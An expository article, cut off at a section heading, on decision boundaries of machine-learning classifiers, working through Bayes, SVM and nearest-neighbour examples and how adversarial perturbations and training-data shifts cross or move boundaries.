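# Decision boundaries of machine-learning classifiers, and how perturbations cross or move them

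## What a decision boundary is and how inputs and boundaries move

A classifier is a function that assigns every input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph with one of ten object names. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each label, usually called a logit in neural networks, and output the label with the highest score. The inputs that receive a given label make up that label's decision region. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where these regions meet and the predicted label changes. Its position depends on the training examples and on the procedure that fits the classifier to them.

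Much of the research on decision boundaries started from the finding that perturbations too small for a person to notice can change the label an accurate image classifier assigns. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) infer from this that the boundary of a conventional deep network lies close to almost every image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it.

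### Scores, thresholds and ties

A two-class classifier needs only one score. It outputs "positive" when the score exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and the boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. For a network that outputs a probability, the usual threshold is 1/2, which corresponds to a logit of 0. The boundary is typically a point on a line when the input is one number and a curve in the plane when it is two. For a photograph, which consists of thousands of numbers, it is typically a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

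With more than two classes, an input is on the decision boundary when two classes tie for the highest score. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. Some papers leave out the requirement that the tie be for the highest score. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, defines the boundary between two classes as every input where their scores are equal. But if "cat" and "dog" both score 2 and "truck" scores 5, the label is "truck" on both sides of the cat–dog tie, so no decision changes there. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore counts a tie as an active boundary only when no third class scores higher. Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have scores that jump without passing through a tie, and their boundary is where the jump occurs.

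### The Bayes classifier and a worked example

The Bayes classifier assigns each input the class that is most probable given that input. No classifier has a lower average error, and the textbook chapter *Bayesian decision theory* gives the short proof. The chance of error at any input is one minus the probability of the chosen class, so choosing the most probable class minimises it. A rule that minimises the error at every input also minimises the average. The Bayes classifier still makes mistakes wherever the classes overlap. It requires the true class probabilities, which nobody knows outside constructed examples, so it serves as a benchmark for other classifiers.

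A constructed example with one number x per input will serve for most of the definitions below. Negative cases follow a normal distribution with mean −1, positive cases one with mean +1, and both have standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/2, which simplifies to 2x. Adding the logarithm of the ratio of the class shares gives the log odds that a case is positive:

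log odds = 2x + ln(share of positives / share of negatives)

The Bayes boundary lies where the log odds are 0. If the classes are equally common, the second term is 0 and the boundary is at x = 0. If negatives make up 90% of cases, the equation becomes 2x = ln 9, and the boundary moves to x ≈ 1.10.

The boundary at 1.10 is past the mean of the positive class. *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001) also shows that when one class is common enough, the best boundary no longer lies between the two means. Here this happens once negatives outnumber positives by more than e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. With the boundary at 1.10, the classifier misses about 54% of positives and raises a false alarm on 1.8% of negatives, for a total error of 7.0%. Leaving the boundary at 0 would miss only 15.9% of positives, but it would also misclassify 15.9% of the far more numerous negatives, for a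 total error of 15.9%.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, derive the general version for normal classes with equal spread, in which the log ratio of the class shares shifts the boundary towards the rarer class. In one dimension, the boundary's distance from the midpoint is the variance times that log ratio, divided by the gap between the means. The same imbalance therefore moves the boundary further when the classes are closer together. With means of −0.5 and +0.5, the same 90% share would move it to 2.20.

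Changing the threshold can move the boundary in exactly the same way. If the classifier for equally common classes outputs the probability of "positive" as its score, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 puts the boundary where 2x = ln(0.9/0.1), so x is again 1.10. This requires no retraining, and every case keeps its old score. One reason to set such a threshold is that errors differ in cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, this rule also puts the boundary for equally common classes at 1.10. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a formula for two normal classes in which class shares and the values of outcomes enter through a single logarithm, so the boundary's position alone does not reveal which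 of them produced it.

This example is simple because the two normal distributions have equal variances. When the variances differ, the equation for the boundary contains a term in x², and one class can occupy two separate stretches of the line with the other class between them. In two or more dimensions, the quadratic terms can also bend the boundary. Boundary curvature measures how far the boundary bends away from a flat surface near a given point.

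### Boundary distance and score margin

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted label. Many papers call it the input margin. The score margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it is negative when the classifier gets the input wrong. Papers use "margin" for both. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes the score margin from the input margin, and both from a distance measured in the network's internal representation of the input.

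Confusing them leads to real errors, because scores have no fixed unit. In the balanced example, let the positive class have score x and the negative class score −x. A positive case at x = 0.5 then has a score margin of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and a boundary distance of 0.5. Doubling all scores raises the score margin to 2. The tie is still at 0, every label is as it was, and the boundary distance is still 0.5. (Where a single score meets a nonzero threshold, the threshold has to double as well.)

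The choice of training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, can have a similar effect. Panahi and colleagues compare two losses on normal classes like these. Cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class, leads to the score 2x, while squared error against targets of −1 and +1 leads to tanh x, which flattens out towards 1 as x grows. At x = 3 the first score is 6 and the second is 0.995, but both scores change sign at 0, so they give the same boundary. A large score margin is evidence that an input is far from the boundary only if there is also a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves.

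"Smallest change" also needs a measure of size, or norm. The l2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Moving a point in the plane by (0.3, −0.4) is a change of 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity. The two norms can differ much more in high dimensions. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Adding 0.01 to each of them is a change of 0.01 in l-infinity and about 0.55 in l2. A boundary distance is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

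### Robust accuracy, and two kinds of bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to a stated size. In the balanced example with the boundary at 0, ordinary accuracy is 84.1%. For perturbations of up to 0.5, only inputs more than 0.5 inside the correct region count, so robust accuracy is 69.1%. For perturbations of up to 1, it is 50%.

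These figures are exact because the boundary is a single known point. For deep networks, Mickisch and colleagues describe the exact distance as intractable in general, so researchers work with bounds. Any change that alters the label gives an upper bound. If a change of length 0.5 does so, the boundary is at most 0.5 away, though a better search may find a shorter change. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) describe the distances from their own search as constrained by an "empirical upper bound". A lower bound requires a proof that no change below some length alters the label, which failed searches cannot provide.

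If a search finds a boundary crossing at distance 0.5 from an input and a proof rules out any crossing below 0.2, the true distance to the boundary is between 0.2 and 0.5. Whether the input withstands perturbations of size 0.3 is unknown. An attack, meaning a search for label-changing perturbations, may well fail to find one of that size even if one exists, and the input then counts as robust. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

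### Crossing a boundary and shifting it

An input's label can change in two ways. A crossing is a change to the input that takes it over a fixed boundary. In a boundary shift, the boundary itself moves because the training data, parameters or threshold changed. In the running example, a case at x = 0.5 becomes negative if it moves to −0.1. It also becomes negative if it stays at 0.5 and the boundary moves from 0 to 1.10. A shift also affects inputs that keep their label. The same shift reduces the boundary distance of a case at x = 1.5 from 1.5 to 0.40, so a perturbation that was too small to make it cross may now be large enough.

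NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, arranges its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life cycle, and the OECD lists evasion and poisoning among the attacks it covers for predictive systems. Evasion changes the input to a finished classifier so that it crosses the boundary, while poisoning tampers with training to shift the boundary. Crossings and shifts can also happen without an attacker. Sensor noise can push an input across a boundary. Lei and colleagues trained the same network designs ten times on the same data with different random seeds and measured how often two runs labeled the same input differently. The boundaries varied between runs, but less when the training set was larger. Developers also shift boundaries on purpose, for instance through adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed, within a size limit, to raise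 the current model's loss.

### Tight boundaries and the space between samples

A tight boundary passes close to the data points it separates. Accuracy does not show whether a boundary is tight. Given one negative training point at −1 and one positive at +1, thresholds at 0 and 0.99 both classify the two points perfectly, but the second is only 0.01 from the positive point. Perfect accuracy on sampled points does not constrain the labels between them unless something else, such as a restriction to straight-line boundaries, makes those labels depend on the labels at the sampled points.

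If a classifier correctly labels 1,000 fresh, independent test inputs, its error rate on further inputs from the same source is very probably below about 0.3%. This limits how often such inputs fall in a wrongly labeled region, but even a very improbable region can lie right beside every test input. The boundary itself usually has probability zero, so the Bayes classifier can give inputs on it either label without changing its error rate, as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) points out for normally distributed classes.

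In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took random weighted averages of images that a network gave the same label, and checked whether the blends kept that label. Blends of two images kept it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it. Other regions can therefore lie between images that the network places in one class. This isn't evidence of mistakes on ordinary inputs, because blends of photographs are not natural photographs.

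Four training points in the plane make these ideas concrete enough to calculate by hand:

| Point | Coordinates | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | positive |
| C | (4, 3) | positive |
| B | (0, 0) | negative |
| D | (2, 4) | negative |
| z | (1.2, 0.9) | none; the query to classify |

A and B are the closest pair with opposite labels, at an l2 distance of 2. Any classifier that gets both right must change its label somewhere on the segment between them, so at least one of the two has a boundary distance of 1 or less. A support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour rule and a decision tree can all classify the four points correctly but have different boundaries, and they may label z differently.

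### What different kinds of evidence can establish

For small cases like this one, an exact derivation gives the boundary, but only for the rule and data used. Theorems apply to every classifier or data set that meets their assumptions, though it is hard to judge whether real data meet them. When researchers change only the training data, they can attribute a boundary shift to that change, at least for the networks and data sets they tried. Measurements of trained classifiers cover large networks that derivations cannot handle, but they describe the boundary only near the inputs chosen for probing (100 test images in the case of Paiton and colleagues), mostly through upper bounds. A single trained model also gives little indication of why its boundary lies where it does. Observing classifiers in use offers the least control, and observers often cannot tell whether an input crossed the boundary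 or the boundary shifted. However, it provides the only direct record of which inputs people submit and what follows from a wrong label.

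## Linear classifiers and support vector machines: boundaries derived exactly

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the boundary and the exact distance from any input to it. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. It outputs "positive" when the score exceeds 0, so the boundary is the set where w·x + b = 0. This set is a line in the plane and, in general, a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space.

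### The distance to a linear boundary

Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one pointing along w raises the score most, by |w| times that length, where |w| is the length of w. Bringing the score to 0 therefore takes a change of length at least |w·x + b| / |w|. A step of exactly that length along w, or against it if the score is positive, is enough. This gives the formula

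boundary distance = |w·x + b| / |w|

In the four-point example, w = (1, −0.5), b = −1 and the query point is z = (1.2, 0.9). The score is 1.2 − 0.45 − 1 = −0.25 and |w| is √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so the Euclidean distance from z to the boundary is 0.25/1.118 ≈ 0.224. In the l-infinity norm, the most effective change moves every coordinate by the full allowed amount, so the sum of the absolute weights replaces |w|. That sum is 1.5, which gives a distance of 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.167.

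Dividing a linear classifier's score by |w| gives the exact distance to the decision boundary because the score changes at the same rate everywhere, which is true of few other classifiers.

### Choosing among the separating lines

In the four-point example, 2x₁ − x₂ equals 4 at A, 5 at C and 0 at B and D. Every line 2x₁ − x₂ = k with k between 0 and 4 therefore separates the positive points from the negative ones. So do lines with other slopes, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. Buhot and Gordon (1998), in *Learning properties of Support Vector Machines*, point out that if one error-free hyperplane exists, infinitely many do. At z, 2x₁ − x₂ is 1.5, so the line 2x₁ − x₂ = k classifies z as positive if k is below 1.5 and as negative if k is above 1.5.

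Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, choose the hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible. A classifier of this kind is a support vector machine, or SVM. Let y be +1 for positive training points and −1 for negative ones, so that y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the classifier gets a point right. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the line where it is, so one can fix the scale by requiring y(w·x + b) = 1 at the nearest points. Their distance is then 1/|w|, and the largest distance comes from the shortest w. The problem becomes:

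minimise ½|w|² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

The factor of one half and the square don't change the solution, but they make the calculus easier. Boser and colleagues use "margin" for the distance 1/|w|, while *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) uses it for the full gap between the classes, 2/|w|. Both are distances in input space, unlike the score margin.

A wide gap gives some protection against random noise. Suppose each coordinate of a training point receives normal noise with standard deviation Δ after training. A point at distance d from the boundary crosses it if the noise toward the boundary exceeds d. The probability of this is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution beyond d/Δ, which is about 0.14% for d = 0.894 and Δ = 0.3. Buhot and Gordon averaged this probability over all training points for randomly labeled data in the limit of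 very many dimensions. When the noise is small, the share of points that cross falls roughly as exp(−κ²/2Δ²), where κ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points.

### The dual problem and support vectors

To solve the constrained problem, Boser and colleagues give each training point i a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

½|w|² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1]

Setting its derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The weights are therefore a combination of training points. Substituting these back leaves the dual problem, in which only the multipliers are unknown:

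maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The solution satisfies the Kuhn–Tucker condition, αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1] = 0, for every point. If a point is beyond the minimum distance, the bracket is positive, so its multiplier αᵢ must be 0 and the point drops out of the sum for w. The points at the minimum distance are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Deleting any other point and retraining gives the same classifier.

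This property also yields an estimate of accuracy. Removing one training point, retraining and testing on the removed point can produce an error only if that point was a support vector. Cortes and Vapnik give the resulting bound: the expected error rate on new inputs is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. With three support vectors among four points, the ratio is 75%, so the bound is almost useless. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, however, Cortes and Vapnik found ratios of at most 3% for classifiers that each recognise one digit, and actual test errors of at most 1.5%. Like test accuracy, the bound does not limit how close the boundary may pass to a new input.

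### Solving the four-point example

Suppose that A, B and D are the support vectors. The condition for B = (0, 0) gives b = −1. For A = (2, 0), it gives 2w₁ − 1 = 1, so w₁ = 1, and for D = (2, 4) it gives 2 + 4w₂ − 1 = −1, so w₂ = −0.5. The boundary is x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 1, or

2x₁ − x₂ = 2

C satisfies its constraint with strict inequality. The equations for the multipliers also have a solution with no negative values, which confirms that this line is optimal.

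| Point | Score w·x + b | Boundary distance | Multiplier α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.894 | 0.625 |
| B | −1 | 0.894 | 0.500 |
| C | +1.5 | 1.342 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| z | −0.25 | 0.224 | none |

The same result follows from geometry. The point of the segment BD nearest to A is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 1.789, and the boundary runs halfway between A and that point, at a right angle to the line joining them. The vertical line x₁ = 1 would be slightly further from A and B, at a distance of 1 from each, but it would put D on the positive side. Including D tilts the boundary and reduces its distance from A and B by about a tenth.

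The boundary does not change if we delete C or move it anywhere in the region where 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 4.

Moving A does shift the boundary. If A goes from (2, 0) to (1.4, 0), the same equations give the boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.4. The query z has not moved, but its value of 1.5 is now above the threshold, so its label changes from negative to positive. To cross the original boundary, z itself would have to move by just over 0.224. The shortest move of A that relabels z is about twice as long, just over 0.447 straight toward the segment BD, because the boundary stays halfway between A and BD and so moves half as far as A.

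Boser and colleagues warn that their classifier is very sensitive to atypical training points near the boundary, whereas a linear classifier trained on mean squared error ignores an outlier in their illustration. The multipliers help find such points, since deleting the support vectors with the largest multipliers widens the gap most. In the example, deleting A widens the gap from 1.79 to 2.24, deleting B widens it to 2.22 and deleting D widens it to 2.00, which matches the order of their multipliers. When Boser and colleagues removed meaningless and ambiguous digit images found this way, the error on test images fell. An attacker who poisons the training data can exploit the same sensitivity.

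### Mislabeled points and the soft margin

Adding a fifth training point E = (3, 0), mislabeled as negative, leaves the maximum-margin problem with no solution. A lies on the segment between B and E, and a linear score at any point on a segment lies between the scores at its ends. If B and E both have negative scores, A must too, so no line can classify all five points as labeled.

Cortes and Vapnik therefore allow a point to miss its constraint at a price. The amount by which point i falls short is its slack ξᵢ, which is the larger of 0 and 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). This quantity is also known as the hinge loss. The soft-margin problem is:

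minimise ½|w|² + C Σ ξᵢ

The user chooses the penalty constant C, which is unrelated to the training point C. In their experiments, Cortes and Vapnik squared the sum of the slacks. A point on the correct side of the boundary still has positive slack if it is closer to the boundary than the constraint allows. Minimising the number of misclassified points, instead of the sum of the slacks, is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method for large data sets.

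The five-point problem is small enough to solve exactly. For every penalty constant of 2/3 or more, the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.5. The mislabeled point E ends up on the positive side, contrary to its label, with a slack of 2.4. Even so, it has moved the boundary. A is on the correct side with a slack of 0.4, but its distance from the boundary has fallen from 0.894 to 0.671. The query z stays negative and is now 0.447 from the boundary.

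For a penalty constant C below 2/3, the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 5/(3C). At C = 0.5 the right-hand side is 3.33, and the boundary is still short of A. At C = 0.25 it is 6.67, and the boundary lies beyond all five points, so the classifier labels them all negative. By then, keeping the weights small reduces the objective more than labelling every training point correctly would, and the negatives outnumber the positives by three to two. A small C therefore gives a wide nominal margin, 1/|w|, but does not guarantee that correctly classified points are far from the boundary.

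### Kernels and curved boundaries

Both the dual problem and the final score use training points only through dot products. Boser and colleagues replace each dot product with a kernel K(u, v), a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The score becomes

score at x = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

Each support vector adds to the score if its label is positive and subtracts if its label is negative, in proportion to its multiplier and its similarity to x. The boundary lies where these contributions and b sum to zero. A valid kernel equals a dot product after some fixed transformation of the inputs into a feature space, often one with many dimensions. The boundary is a hyperplane in that space and usually a curved surface in the input space.

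On the postal digits, Cortes and Vapnik used the kernel (u·v + 1)ᵈ, which gives polynomial boundaries of degree d. They trained on 7,300 images of 256 pixels and tested on 2,000. The error was 12.0% with flat boundaries, 4.7% with degree 2 and 4.3% with degree 7. The degree-7 feature space had about 10¹⁶ dimensions, but each classifier had only 190 support vectors on average. Cortes and Vapnik saw no sign of overfitting, in which a classifier fits its training data closely but does badly on new inputs.

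The Gaussian kernel is exp(−|u − v|²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so σ sets how far a training point's influence reaches. Changing σ can relabel z even with the same training data. With σ = 0.5 and no slack, the four training points hardly affect one another, all multipliers are close to 1 and b is almost 0. A, which is nearer to z, then adds about 0.055 to the score at z and B subtracts about 0.011, so z is positive. With σ = 3, the score at z is about −0.10, so z is negative, as it was with the straight line. C is now also a support vector, so deleting it would no longer be harmless.

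At very large σ the boundary becomes almost straight, because the kernel is close to 1 − |u − v|²/(2σ²). Expanding the square gives a constant, a term in |x|² and a term in xᵢ·x. The condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 cancels the |x|² term, which leaves a linear score. Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, therefore conclude that a full search over σ and the penalty constant makes it unnecessary to try a linear SVM as well.

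Linear and Gaussian SVMs behave very differently far from all training points. At (100, 0), the linear classifier from the four-point example has a score of 99, although it has no data near that input. With the Gaussian kernel, every similarity there is practically 0, so the score is just b and its sign determines the label. For σ = 3, b is about −0.34, so the classifier labels (100, 0) negative. No nearby data supports either label, but the small Gaussian score does not look like strong evidence.

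*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) describes a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. The Gaussian kernel approaches this kernel as σ shrinks to 0. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training set almost perfectly, but it gives every other input the same label, so its test error can stay at 50% however large the training set is.

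### Regularisation as protection against perturbed training points

The term ½|w|² in the soft-margin problem is an example of regularisation, an addition to the training loss that penalises large weights. The usual explanation for its benefit is that it limits how complex a classifier can be. Xu and colleagues prove that it also has an exact interpretation in terms of perturbations. They use the unsquared penalty c|w|, which gives the same classifiers as the squared one after an adjustment of the constant. If no hyperplane separates the m training points, these two problems have the same solutions:

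1. Minimise c|w| + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).
2. Minimise the largest value that Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) can reach when the perturbations satisfy |δ₁| + … + |δₘ| ≤ c.

The second problem has no regularisation term. Instead, an imaginary opponent sees the chosen w and b, then shifts the training points to maximise the total hinge loss, with a combined budget of c for all the shifts.

The proof compares the two losses for a fixed classifier. Shifting a point by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most |w| times the length of the shift, so the whole budget can add at most c|w|. Because no hyperplane separates the data, at least one point is on the wrong side, and its loss rises at the full rate as it moves further in that direction. The opponent can therefore always add exactly c|w| by using the whole budget on this point. The two losses are thus equal for every classifier, so they have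 the same minimum.

In the five-point example, the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.5 has w = (0.8, −0.4) and a total hinge loss of 2.8. With a perturbation budget of 1, the worst-case loss is 2.8 + 0.894 ≈ 3.69, reached for instance by moving E one unit further into the positive region. The same line solves the worst-case problem for every budget below about 1.34. Above that, the best solution is w = 0 and b = −1. This classifier labels every input negative, so perturbations can't change its output, but it can't tell the classes apart either.

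The requirement that the data be inseparable is necessary. With only the original four points and a budget below 0.894, scaling up w and b enough can keep every point's hinge loss at zero even after the worst shift. Many lines then tie for the lowest worst-case loss, whereas the regularised problem still penalises the larger weights.

The equivalence holds for other norms too. If the budget limits the l-infinity norm of the shifts, the matching penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, for the same reason this sum appeared in the distance formula. Choosing a regulariser therefore amounts to assuming which perturbations are likely.

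Xu and colleagues also use the idea to explain why SVMs generalise. They treat a test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both grow, almost every test point can be paired with a training point that has the same label and lies within any fixed distance of it. They use this to prove that the SVM's error rate approaches that of the Bayes classifier, given a sufficiently rich and smooth kernel and a constant c that shrinks slowly enough.

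### What the equivalence leaves open

All training points share the budget, so it is much weaker than it may sound. With 1,000 points and c = 1, the opponent can move one point by 1 or all of them by 0.001. When robust accuracy is measured, every input can move by the full amount. Covering that case here would take a total budget of 1,000, and Xu and colleagues consider the correspondingly large penalty too conservative. This difference is easy to overlook. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) states the summed budget correctly in the main text, but its abstract describes an opponent who may move points within a ball of fixed radius.

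The worst case is also measured in hinge loss, which can rise without any change of label. Pushing E further into the positive region adds as much hinge loss as pushing A across the boundary, although E was already misclassified. The theorem does not limit how far the boundary can shift, because the opponent moves points only after the classifier has fixed w and b. Moving A to (1.4, 0) before training can change w and b, so the theorem does not guarantee that z will keep its label.

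With a kernel, the perturbations lie in the feature space. For the Gaussian kernel, an input change of length d moves the transformed point by √(2 − 2exp(−d²/(2σ²))). An input change of length 0.5 therefore moves the point by 0.89 when σ = 0.5, but only by 0.17 when σ = 3. Protection against all feature-space shifts of size up to c covers every input change that produces a shift no larger than c, but when σ is small, the same c covers only much smaller input changes.

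A further difficulty is that the Gaussian kernel makes distinct training points separable in the feature space, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Xu and colleagues show that the regularised loss is then still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the two may not be equal. The actual distance between a trained kernel classifier's boundary and its inputs therefore has to be measured.

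## Nearest neighbours and decision trees: boundaries derived exactly

A one-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Training only stores the data, so the stored points and the distance metric determine the boundary. The boundary can bend as much as a kernel SVM's, but its exact distance from an input can still be calculated.

### Voronoi cells and the walls between them

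The inputs that are closer to one training point than to any other form that point's Voronoi cell. In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) write this cell as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other training point. Each half-space ends at the bisector, the flat surface halfway between the cell's training point and the other one. The decision boundary consists of the walls between neighbouring cells with different labels.

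For the four training points A, B, C and D, the boundary has three straight pieces. It follows the vertical line x₁ = 1, halfway between A and B, up to (1, 2). From there it runs right along x₂ = 2, halfway between A and D, to (2.25, 2), and then up along x₂ = 2x₁ − 2.5, halfway between C and D. The query z = (1.2, 0.9) is 1.20 from A and 1.5 from B, so 1-NN labels it positive, whereas the linear SVM labeled it negative. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0.9), at a distance of 0.2.

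*Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2022) calls a training point relevant if omitting it could change the label of some input. Relevant points are the counterpart of support vectors. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2021) proves that the relevant points alone give every input the same label as the full training set. In the example, all four points are relevant. Deleting C left the SVM unchanged, but without C the 1-NN rule would label (4, 3) negative, because D is closer to that input than A is.

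Under 1-NN, every training point's distance to the boundary is at least half its distance to the nearest point with a different label. A and B are each 1 from the boundary, the largest distance that both can have at once, compared with 0.894 under the SVM. Kim and colleagues prove a related result for an attacker who can move each training point only within its own Voronoi cell. Against this attacker, 1-NN is the only rule that keeps every training point correctly classified, apart from differences in how points on the cell walls are labelled. This result follows almost directly from the definition of the attacker, and it does not cover new inputs.

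Nearest-neighbour classification takes every label as correct, so adding the mislabeled negative point E = (3, 0) gives E a cell of its own, which contains every input with x₁ > 2.5 and x₁ + 3x₂ < 8. This wrong region runs from 2.5 to 8 on the horizontal axis and extends downward without limit. A's distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5. The soft-margin SVM put E on the positive side and left A 0.671 from the boundary. Nothing changes for z, because E is too far away to affect the boundary between A and B.

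### Finding the nearest crossing

Moving an input straight toward a training point with another label can overestimate the shortest distance that changes the input's label. From z toward B, the label changes after 0.25, although the shortest crossing, directly to the left, has length 0.2. The error can be much larger. With only A and B as training points, an input at (1.2, 10) is 0.2 from the boundary, but the straight path to B crosses it after 1.68.

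Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use this kind of counterexample to refute an earlier claim that the nearest crossing must lie on such a line. Their exact method takes each training point xⱼ whose label differs from that of the input z and looks for the shortest change δ that makes xⱼ closer than every training point xᵢ with z's label:

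minimise ½|δ|² subject to |z + δ − xⱼ|² ≤ |z + δ − xᵢ|² for every such xᵢ

The terms in |δ|² cancel, which leaves linear constraints:

δ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ (|z − xⱼ|² − |z − xᵢ|²)/2

This is a convex quadratic programme, like the SVM problem. Solving it for every xⱼ and keeping the shortest δ gives the exact boundary distance. This takes time polynomial in the number of points and dimensions, whereas constructing the whole Voronoi diagram takes time exponential in the dimension.

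Each programme has a dual with one multiplier per constraint, and any choice of non-negative multipliers gives a lower bound on the distance. If only one multiplier is nonzero, the best bound has a simple formula:

(|z − xⱼ|² − |z − xᵢ|²) / (2|xⱼ − xᵢ|), or 0 if this is negative

This is the distance from z to the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ. For xⱼ to become the nearest point, the input must get past the bisector between xⱼ and every xᵢ, so it must move at least as far as the most distant of these bisectors. Taking the largest distance over i and then the smallest over j therefore gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

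For the query z, the bound of 0.2 is exact. The bound is smaller than the true distance when the nearest crossing is at a corner. The input (0.5, 2.5) is negative, and to enter A's cell it has to cross both x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Each line is 0.5 away, so the bound is 0.5, but the nearest point that reaches both lines is the corner (1, 2), which is 0.707 away. Nearest crossings at corners are normal in high dimensions. In 100 of these programmes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found about 50 nonzero multipliers on average, which puts the solution on about 50 bisectors at once.

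An even simpler bound uses only the input's distances to the nearest training point with its current label and the nearest with another label. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so the label cannot change until the move reaches half the difference between them. For z this gives (1.5 − 1.204)/2 ≈ 0.148. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends this bound to learned distance measures by also dividing the difference by a constant that limits how fast the learned distance can change.

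### Exact distances on images

For each MNIST test image, about 54,000 training images have other labels, and each of these has its own quadratic programme. Wang and colleagues sorted the training images by distance and used the lower bound to skip those that could not give the nearest crossing, which left an average of 2.53 programmes to solve per test image. For 100 correctly classified test images, the exact mean l2 distance was 1.491. Moving straight toward a nearby image of another class gave a mean of 1.851, 24% above the exact mean, and trying ten such images reduced it only to 1.755. The lower bound averaged 1.370.

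They then compared 1-NN with a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, for perturbations of up to 0.1 in the l-infinity norm. Robust error here is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Data | Classifier | Test error | Error under attack | Proven limit on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
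| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

For 1-NN, the last two columns agree because the calculation is exact. On MNIST, the network's robust error is at least 81.68%, and the verification method could not rule out 100%. 1-NN made about three times as many errors as the network on unperturbed MNIST images but was far harder to attack.

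On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, most of this advantage disappears. The robust error of 1-NN is only 3.6 percentage points below the network's error under the attack, and its ordinary error is 14 points higher than the network's. Wang and colleagues warn that on harder datasets such as CIFAR or ImageNet, 1-NN's ordinary error would be too high for a useful comparison, and they do not claim that 1-NN is the better model. The comparison is also dated, since it uses a single four-layer network from 2019.

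One proposed explanation for the result on digits is the shape of the Voronoi cells. Realistic images may occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's claim that, under certain assumptions, the cells extend at right angles to that surface. Adversarial perturbations are believed to move images in these directions, so long cells would leave room for an image to move without changing its label.

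### More neighbours

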